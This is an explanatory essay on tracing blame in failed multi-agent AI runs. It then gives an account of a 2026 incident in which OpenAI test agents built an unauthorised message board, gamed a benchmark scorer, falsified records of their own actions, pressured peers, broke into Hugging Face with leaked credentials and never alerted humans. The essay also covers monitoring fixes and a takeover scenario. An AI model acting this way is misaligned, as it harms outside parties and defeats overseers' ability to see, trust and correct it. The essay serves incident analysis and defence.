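The jobs in Who&When are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of real-world tasks for AI assistants. For 126 of the logs, a program designed a new team of GPT-4o agents for each question, and the researchers kept the runs that failed. These logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files, among other things.

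Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they named the agent and step responsible for the failure, explained the mistake, and marked whether they were unsure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked each other's work. The labeling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

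The experts' written instructions differ slightly from the formal rule. The experts had to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and only then look for the step. In Ana's log, an expert could reasonably decide that claiming to have made a check is worse than misreading an ambiguous date, and so label step 4 instead of step 2, which the formal rule gives. The experts also chose labels by reading and discussion, and the procedure didn't include running a corrected version of each job to see whether it succeeded.

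Long logs are probably harder to label reliably. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label another set of failed runs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120. So when a model disagrees with a label on a long log, the label may be wrong.

### Three ways to read a log

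Zhang and colleagues tested three methods with GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers wrong.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

The table shows how often each method was right when the model didn't know the correct answer to the original question:

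| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On logs from the generated teams, all three methods found the step that caused the failure less often than guessing would. Zhang and colleagues write that every method beat guessing at naming the agent responsible, but by their own figures the step-by-step method didn't on these logs.

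According to the paper's summary, the best method found the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%, but these are averages from two different methods. Reading everything at once finds the agent 53.5% of the time and the step only 8.7% of the time. Going step by step finds the step 14.2% of the time but the agent only 32.1% of the time.

It makes sense that the methods have different strengths. A model that checks a log one step at a time has to notice at step 2 that 05/06 could mean 5 June, before it has seen any later sign of a problem. A single false alarm also ends the search. At each step, the model has to reread all the earlier entries, so if the error is at step 100 of 130, it reads 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 entries, compared with 130 if it read the whole log once.

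Identifying the agent that caused a failure is much easier than identifying the step where it happened, because there are fewer agents than steps and a model can blame the right agent for the wrong thing. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 6.9%.

### The best results of 2026

Two papers from the second half of 2026 report the best results so far, and both trace how information moved through the log.

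*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn the log into a graph. Each point describes what an agent received and produced, and links show where a later agent reused earlier work. The model then works backward through the graph. In Ana's case, it would go from the ticket to the order for 5 May, then to the calendar agent's report. It moves the blame to an earlier point only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

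*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly links each step to the steps that used its results. In one example, a web agent retrieves a table of popular films, an assistant compares it with another table, and the team answers that five films appear in both, when the correct answer is six. The missing film was in the retrieved table, but the assistant left it out of the comparison. The method correctly identifies the comparison as the source of the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer.

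| Method and model | Logs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | Generated teams | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| All at once, Claude Opus 5 | Generated teams | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Generated teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | Magentic-One | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| All at once, Claude Opus 5 | Magentic-One | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
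| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | All 184 logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Most of the improvement on the generated teams seems to come from the newer model. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 added 33 percentage points to step accuracy, and the map added another 9. The format of the log matters more for weaker models. Simply grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%.

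Some of the remaining errors are off by only one step. When GLM-5.2 read all 184 logs at once, it found the exact step in 17.9% of cases and was within one step in 46.7%. An error of one step hardly matters to a person who is going to read that part of the log anyway. The method from Deng and colleagues was within one step in 57.1% of cases, so its lead over GLM-5.2 is about 10 points on this measure, compared with 35 for exact matches.

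There has been less progress on the long Magentic-One logs. The 29.3% figure represents 17 of 58 logs, and a 2025 method had already reached it with GPT-4o. With so few logs, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Deng and colleagues report only the combined result, which doesn't show how well their method handles long logs.

Good results for naming the agent on these logs may not mean much either. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a scoring rule that learns from no labelled examples. The rule named the right agent in 65.5% of the Magentic-One logs, slightly more than Opus 5 did with the map, but in 55 of the 58 logs it picked the last step.

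### Planted errors are easier to find

Deng and colleagues also report much higher figures on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step. These figures aren't comparable with the Who&When results. Even when GLM-5.2 reads the whole log at once, it finds the step in 69.7% of the Pro logs, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. The method and model are the same, so the difference has to come from the logs and the scoring.

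*ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by planting one error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. Its labels have a firmer basis than expert opinion because each job had succeeded without the error.

But planting an error can leave traces in the log. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of Pro logs, from an agent that plays text games, no reasoning appears after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of the game. Deng and colleagues included this agent's logs in their step score but excluded them from their agent score, which covers only 89 logs. Some Pro logs also have several acceptable answers, which makes a correct guess more likely.

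The results on Who&When are the better guide for a company with ordinary failures, and they suggest that the best methods miss the exact step about half the time. That's too unreliable for deciding who pays for Ana's ticket, but the diagnoses can still help improve the system. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the same program alone. Even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made the most decisive errors overall.

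### Two errors that are each enough

Suppose the calendar agent misreads the date as before, and the flight agent also books Porto instead of Lisbon. Either error alone would ruin the trip.

| Correction | Ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Porto, 5 May | Failure |
| Date only (step 2 or 4) | Porto, 4 June | Failure |
| City only (step 6) | Lisbon, 5 May | Failure |
| Date and city | Lisbon, 4 June | Success |

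Correcting any single step doesn't lead to success, so C is empty and has no earliest step. Under the rule, no agent made a decisive error, even though two agents each made a mistake that would have ruined the trip on its own.

We could look for the smallest set of corrections that works, but there are two such sets. We could correct either steps 2 and 6 or steps 4 and 6. Both sets include the flight agent, but we can't use this method to decide between the calendar agent and the checking agent.

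The original definition can also be read another way. Zhang and colleagues say that the steps after a correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this means that every later agent now acts correctly, correcting the date at step 2 also fixes the city at step 6, and the calendar agent gets all the blame, but only because it acted first. If the agents had chosen the city before the date, whoever chose Porto would get the blame under the same reading.

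Sometimes there is no mistake to correct, as when three agents with valid $200 tokens together overspend Ana's $500 budget. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say the outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents as a group. The experts who labelled Who&When were instructed to choose one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, so a model that correctly answered "all three" would get no credit.

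*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that combines several annotators' views and lets more than one step count as a cause. This seems closer to how people investigate accidents, although it makes the results harder to summarise as a single percentage.

### Who acted, what caused the harm, and who is answerable

"Which agent did it?" can mean three different things.

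Identity records can show which instance acted if each instance has its own identifier and key. For example, they could show that the seventeenth of forty flight agents bought the ticket at 14:02, and a delegation record could show that it was acting for Ana through her assistant.

An investigator can't tell from identity records alone which act caused the harm. If the calendar agent had read the date correctly, the trip would have gone well, but the same instances would have acted in the same order with the same credentials, so the identity records would have looked the same. The investigator also needs the invitation and the messages, and has to judge what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

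**Who is answerable?** The answer to this question can be different again. Suppose the assistant's company runs the calendar agent, and an outside firm runs the checking agent under a contract that makes the firm cover any wrong date the agent approves. The decisive error is still at step 2, but the outside firm may owe Ana the price of the ticket. An agent can't pay or lose its job, so the answerable party has to be a person or an organisation.

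Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which looks for the agent that produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which looks for the person or organisation accountable for it. They describe three ways to lose track of who is accountable. Several people or organisations may share one account, an agent may serve several users without recording whose task it is doing, or nobody may have linked the agent's identity to an owner. Better records can fix all three, but Reid and colleagues leave legal liability to lawyers and regulators.

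### Logs, instance identifiers and named owners

Reid and colleagues recommend three measures for causal attribution, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The first is a log of the whole execution chain, including each agent's actions, the messages between agents, intermediate results and relevant context. Elsewhere they also suggest recording what each agent concluded from the information it received. In Ana's case, a log of outputs shows only that the calendar agent reported 6 May. Without the invitation, an investigator can't tell whether the agent misread the date or the organisers wrote the wrong one.

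Reid and colleagues support logging by pointing out that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires it, but this doesn't show how much logging helps. TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), provides better evidence. Its logs include the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), using these full logs improved results by up to 76.5% compared with logs of outputs alone. If this is a relative gain, as seems likely, an accuracy of 20% would rise to about 35%. This is the largest gain reported, so a typical one would be smaller.

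Complete logs are harder to get when an outside company runs one of the agents. Reid and colleagues propose having each company sign its own agents' records and using a shared log to make later changes detectable. A signed record can still be false, and the investigator also needs a trace identifier or something similar to link the companies' records.

The second measure is a lasting identifier for each instance, not just for each type of agent. The case for this is mostly logical, since copies that share an identifier look the same in the log. Reid and colleagues don't cite an experiment that measures how much separate identifiers improve attribution. Who&When can't provide that evidence either, because its logs contain at most five agents, while the July 2026 incident at OpenAI that METR later reconstructed involved about 1,200.

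The third measure is to decide in advance who will be accountable. Responsibility can go to the owner of a system, the person who approves an action, or the person in charge of a particular safeguard. For Ana's trip, the companies might agree on something like this:

| Problem | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Wrong date or city on a ticket | The assistant's company |
| A check that never took place | The firm that runs the checking agent |
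| Total spending above Ana's limit | The owner of the budget control |

The main advantage is that Ana doesn't have to wait for somebody to find the decisive error. If her ticket is for Porto on 5 May, the assistant's company refunds her and can then investigate whether to recover the money from anyone else. This also works when two errors were each enough to cause the failure, or when three agents together overspent without any of them making a mistake.

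Reid and colleagues cite no study for this measure and report no test of it. The results on Who&When offer some indirect support, because a company that can find the right step only about half the time shouldn't make every refund depend on finding it. A wrong date that the checking agent never examined falls under both of the first two rows of the table, so the companies would still need to agree on which row takes priority. The people named in the table also need the authority to change or stop the agents they answer for. Otherwise, Ana might get her €240 back but receive another ticket for the wrong month on her next trip.

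## The OpenAI agents that built their own message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to message each other during tests in which each was supposed to work alone. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to do either.

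The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as METR's report.

About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

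### A note about a missing file

The first message board began in May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It had access to Artifactory, a service from which OpenAI's agents install software packages, so it left a note there asking others to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't have to break into anything to do this.

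Staff noticed some of what the agents were doing. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. Response leaders didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair.

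Removing the shared login did not stop the agents from making a new message board. They could still create folders in Artifactory without logging in, and they wrote messages in the folder names.

### Five days in July

The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret text. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

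| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 17:00 | Some agents are already exchanging messages through Artifactory |
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task asks for ideas, which starts the main board |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others join the attack |
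| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation, and the company begins to stop the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks ExploitGym from running at all |

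The intrusion gave the agents control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and access to some private data. It grew out of a larger joint effort to trick the program that scored the tests. As part of that effort, some agents learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions.

METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. An outside process probably ended them, since they hadn't discussed running out of budget at that time. With so many agents gone, the attack was already weakening when Hugging Face locked the others out, and nobody knows how far it would have gone.

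### Handles, message types and mailboxes

Each agent on the board picked its own handle, often based on its task. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. Ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and chose a variant of that name to tell the two apart. OpenAI redacted part of the second name, so METR writes it as PHASEONE[big]. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent.

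Messages started with "zz" because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these came out on top. The type of message usually came next, such as ASK or ANSWER, and many messages also named a sender, a recipient and a place to reply. METR sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July roughly as follows:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
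| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

That comes to about 60 messages per agent. The agents also shared at least 5,161 files. A single entry could hold only a little text, so they split each file into almost 190 pieces on average.

The board soon became too long to read comfortably. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries alone took up 14 megabytes. One agent made a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same idea, apparently independently. It then tried to write to 23619B, an agent with the same task, but 23619B didn't have a mailbox. The idea spread anyway. Another agent looked inside a mailbox that was seven minutes old, copied the design, and eventually collected 124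 entries in its own.

As that example shows, the mailboxes weren't private. A supervisor who knew about the board could have read all of it, and the labels would have made it easier to sort than an ordinary chat. The hard part was recognizing that folder names in a package service were messages, which is the same problem that shared files pose, but on a much larger scale.

### One coordinator among many

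PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which had a much larger budget left. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big].

METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% on 11 July as other coordinators took over. These estimates are rough because they compare two different ways of counting assignments, but they suggest that blocking PHASEONE[big], the most prominent agent, wouldn't have stopped the others. PHASEONE[big] also wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

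Some of its assignments were to recruit volunteers for experiments that could end the volunteer's run. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and could be pushy. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A appears to have gone ahead.

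### HOLD, GO and VETO

The agents developed a small set of words for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to approve an action, and VETO to forbid one. The "owner" of a file was the only agent supposed to change it.

This sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file owned by agent B disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a backup but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and wrote that it was holding its own changes and monitoring the target program.

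In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None of them replied in time, so it went ahead. Another agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that ignored requests to pause. A HOLD on the board worked only if the other agents complied, whereas a gateway can block a request.

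The rules also began to replace the limits of the original task. One agent that obtained credentials for an outside cloud service noted that no other agent had posted a HOLD on the board against using them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

### Why they joined

The agents' stated reasons come from their chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an action. METR had a model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most agents received several labels:

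| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. Still, only a quarter of the agents had a direct assignment, so most seem to have joined without one.

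The agents already had a way to produce correct answers. They were interested in the scorer because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while METR puts more weight on learning about the scorer. The labels are consistent with both accounts because the two reasons overlap heavily. When limited to one main reason per agent, the model assigned learning about the scorer to about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier records to about 30%. Records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked, so the exact split doesn't mean much.

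METR also stresses that agents wanted to help their "peers", even at their own expense. There are vivid examples of this, but only 21 of 100 agents showed it as a reason, so it was probably not what drew most of them into the attack. Many of the agents that made sacrifices also believed their own task was already lost, so they gave up little by helping others.

### Refusals

The agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

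A few agents refused. One quoted by OpenAI saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but it kept using its stolen login.

In the best-documented veto, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access to it. The agent asked the board for consent. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent complied. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face logins and later opened the first way into the company's servers. An agent that objects to one harmful act may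 still commit others, so a supervisor shouldn't treat an objection as proof that the agent is safe.

### Why no agent told a human

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six such agents, and none of them did. One found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and didn't look for one. Some posted warnings on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

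A hotline for reporting other agents would help the agents that saw no way to report. It would do less for an agent that doesn't consider reporting part of its job. The July transcripts can't show how many agents would have used a hotline, but fewer than one in 200 considered making a report, so providing a hotline probably wouldn't be enough. The agents' instructions or training would have to make reporting part of the task.

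Reports would also need checking, because an agent could report a rival to get it out of the way, as happened between competing agents in the vending-machine games. On this board, an agent could also have done so under somebody else's name.

### Anyone could post under any name

Nothing on the board tied a handle to an agent. METR found that a handle usually referred to the same agent throughout, but this was only a convention.

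At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent announced that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action on one of the machines. It had confused two handles. A different agent noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone". Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23 posted a new policy requiring a signature on any future GO because of the impersonation.

The scheme used ordinary public-key signatures. An agent posted its public key with its handle, then added a signature to the end of each message meant to be verifiable.

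Nineteen agents posted public keys between 07:33 and 09:50. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23. One agent reserved its key for important approvals because it thought signatures would make coordination more trustworthy. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so it had no more proof of who sent the message than a typed name would have given.

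Suppose an agent did check, and found that a GO from CDA23 had a valid signature.

| Question | What the signature shows |
|---|---|
| Did the holder of CDA23's key sign this text? | Yes, unless someone has stolen the key |
| Has anybody changed the text since? | No |
| Is this the agent that used the name CDA23 the day before? | Unknown, because the key is new |
| Which model and which run produced the message? | Unknown |
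| Did a person authorise the action? | Unknown |

The only evidence that a key belonged to a particular agent was the claim of whoever posted it. If an impostor had posted a key under CDA23's name first, its messages would have passed every check. Unless the signed text included a time or a one-time number, another agent could also have copied an old GO message and posted it again.

The last row of the table matters most for a supervisor. With delegated tokens, an authorisation server checks Ana's login and names her as the person the agent acts for. On the board, none of the keys was backed by a person. CDA23 could use its signature to prove that it had written a GO, but it had no right to approve an attack on another company's systems.

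The agents often missed this distinction. OpenAI reported one case in which an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm. Then another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. A signature would have made that message easier to trace but no more legitimate.

A signature also didn't lead the investigators to a run. METR didn't find the transcript of the agent that introduced the scheme. It wasn't in the first set of transcripts, and METR ran out of time to search the larger set.

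### Tracing 100 messages

To find out who wrote a message, the investigators had to match the board with the agents' transcripts. A transcript contains an agent's actions, so the writer's transcript should include the command that created the message.

The first attempt to identify which agents wrote the messages failed for most of them. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could tell which agent wrote the message for only 3 of those 15. OpenAI later identified 6, and its larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. An investigation based on those transcripts could have missed most of the attack while appearing to have plenty of evidence.

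OpenAI then ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew 100 new messages and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the exact action behind each one:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
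| Did not find the agent | 1 |

METR's detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which would bring the total to 101, but one message barely affects the result. In some of these cases, the transcript stopped too early. In two, the agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) had reset and wiped the relevant part. That agent later wrote that it saw messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending.

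METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this reasonably well, because if the true share were only 95%, 99 or more of 100 sampled items would come from those agents only about 4% of the time. The transcripts themselves contain a bit over 90% of the activity, with a margin of error of about five points either way.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts didn't give a time for each action. They found points where an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Most of the timeline is therefore reliable, but events close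 together may be in the wrong order where an agent rarely saw the time.

This method can establish who wrote a message. It is harder to determine which message caused the attack. Automated attribution tries to do this, but it already has trouble with logs of 130 steps. The method also depends entirely on having the operator's transcripts. Hugging Face could see the attack in its own logs, but without those transcripts it couldn't have worked out which of 1,200 agents had shared the stolen logins.

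### What the investigators could have missed

Agents also communicated elsewhere in Artifactory, through an outside service, and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages within Artifactory. METR finds this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents had falsified. All the cases found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But the search for them missed at least one known case, and a more skilful change would be harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the board much, but can't rule it out.

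OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. METR gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the period nearly all the transcripts come from. The investigators didn't examine the boards that agents used in training in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or the company's safeguards.

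OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some decisions about the text. That is a good reason to want investigators whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

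The most awkward limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. Transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so people could read only selected parts. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one of the charts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious. The second suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the board had approved the change. The second analysis agent had made the same mistake as the agents it was reading about, treating approval from other agents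 as permission. METR found no clear case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

### A warning shot, or half of a takeover?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It blames four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admits leaving out safeguards that it uses in its products.

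According to OpenAI, the unauthorised communication probably grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. An agent would leave a note for itself to use later, another would find it, and both would discover that they could communicate this way. The rate of serious unauthorised communication rose during a training run that contributed to the internal model. This makes the incident look less like a one-off, because companies want agents that cooperate and don't give up easily.

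Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a darker conclusion in her personal view. She says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Writing in late August, she expected that within about six months agents would be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that keep running without the company's knowledge. Such a group could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gradually gain control of the company as staff handed over more of their work.

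The 50% figure expresses alarm more than it informs, because nobody can measure what fraction of the way to a takeover an incident is. Cotra's argument depends on whether agents would keep a project going across runs and hide it from people. There is some evidence that they would keep it going. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The evidence is mostly against their hiding it, since the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans and left their messages where staff could find them. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

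Others see a system that was trying very hard to finish a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He said this in July, before METR had described how the agents organised themselves. His reading fits the agents' interest in the scorer well, but it fits less well with some agents giving up their own run to help others. Those agents often thought they had nothing left to lose, though.

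The two readings differ more on the agents' motives than on the danger. Hugging Face lost control of part of its systems whether the agents were seeking power or trying to pass their tasks. The motive matters for the remedy, because removing impossible tasks would help a lot if the agents were trying to pass, but much less if they were seeking power.

### What OpenAI changed

Responders immediately stopped the tests. On 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that research environment and locked away the internal model. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

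The longer-term changes that OpenAI announced that day fall into three groups:

- **Isolation.** Agents run in more isolated environments, with extra barriers so that one compromised service doesn't open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Monitoring.** Another system must read the chains of thought in all training and evaluation where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
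- **Training.** OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim after it had studied the incident and used what it learned to improve its monitors. A group of agents that communicates in some new way would be a fairer test.

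The 30-minute rule may be the most useful change. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff found the message board, but they let the run continue. Under the new rule, the default for a severe alert is to pause, so nobody has to understand the whole situation before acting. The main board received an average of 6.6 messages a minute in its first three hours, so a pause after half an hour would have come after about 200 messages instead of 70,000. The rule helps only if somebody classifies the alert as severe, and in June a few notes in a package service evidently didn't look that serious.

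Companies besides OpenAI also have to recognise such notes. METR mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, and refers to a UK AI Security Institute report about unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. Blocking Artifactory won't help a company whose agents leave their first note in a calendar or a code repository.
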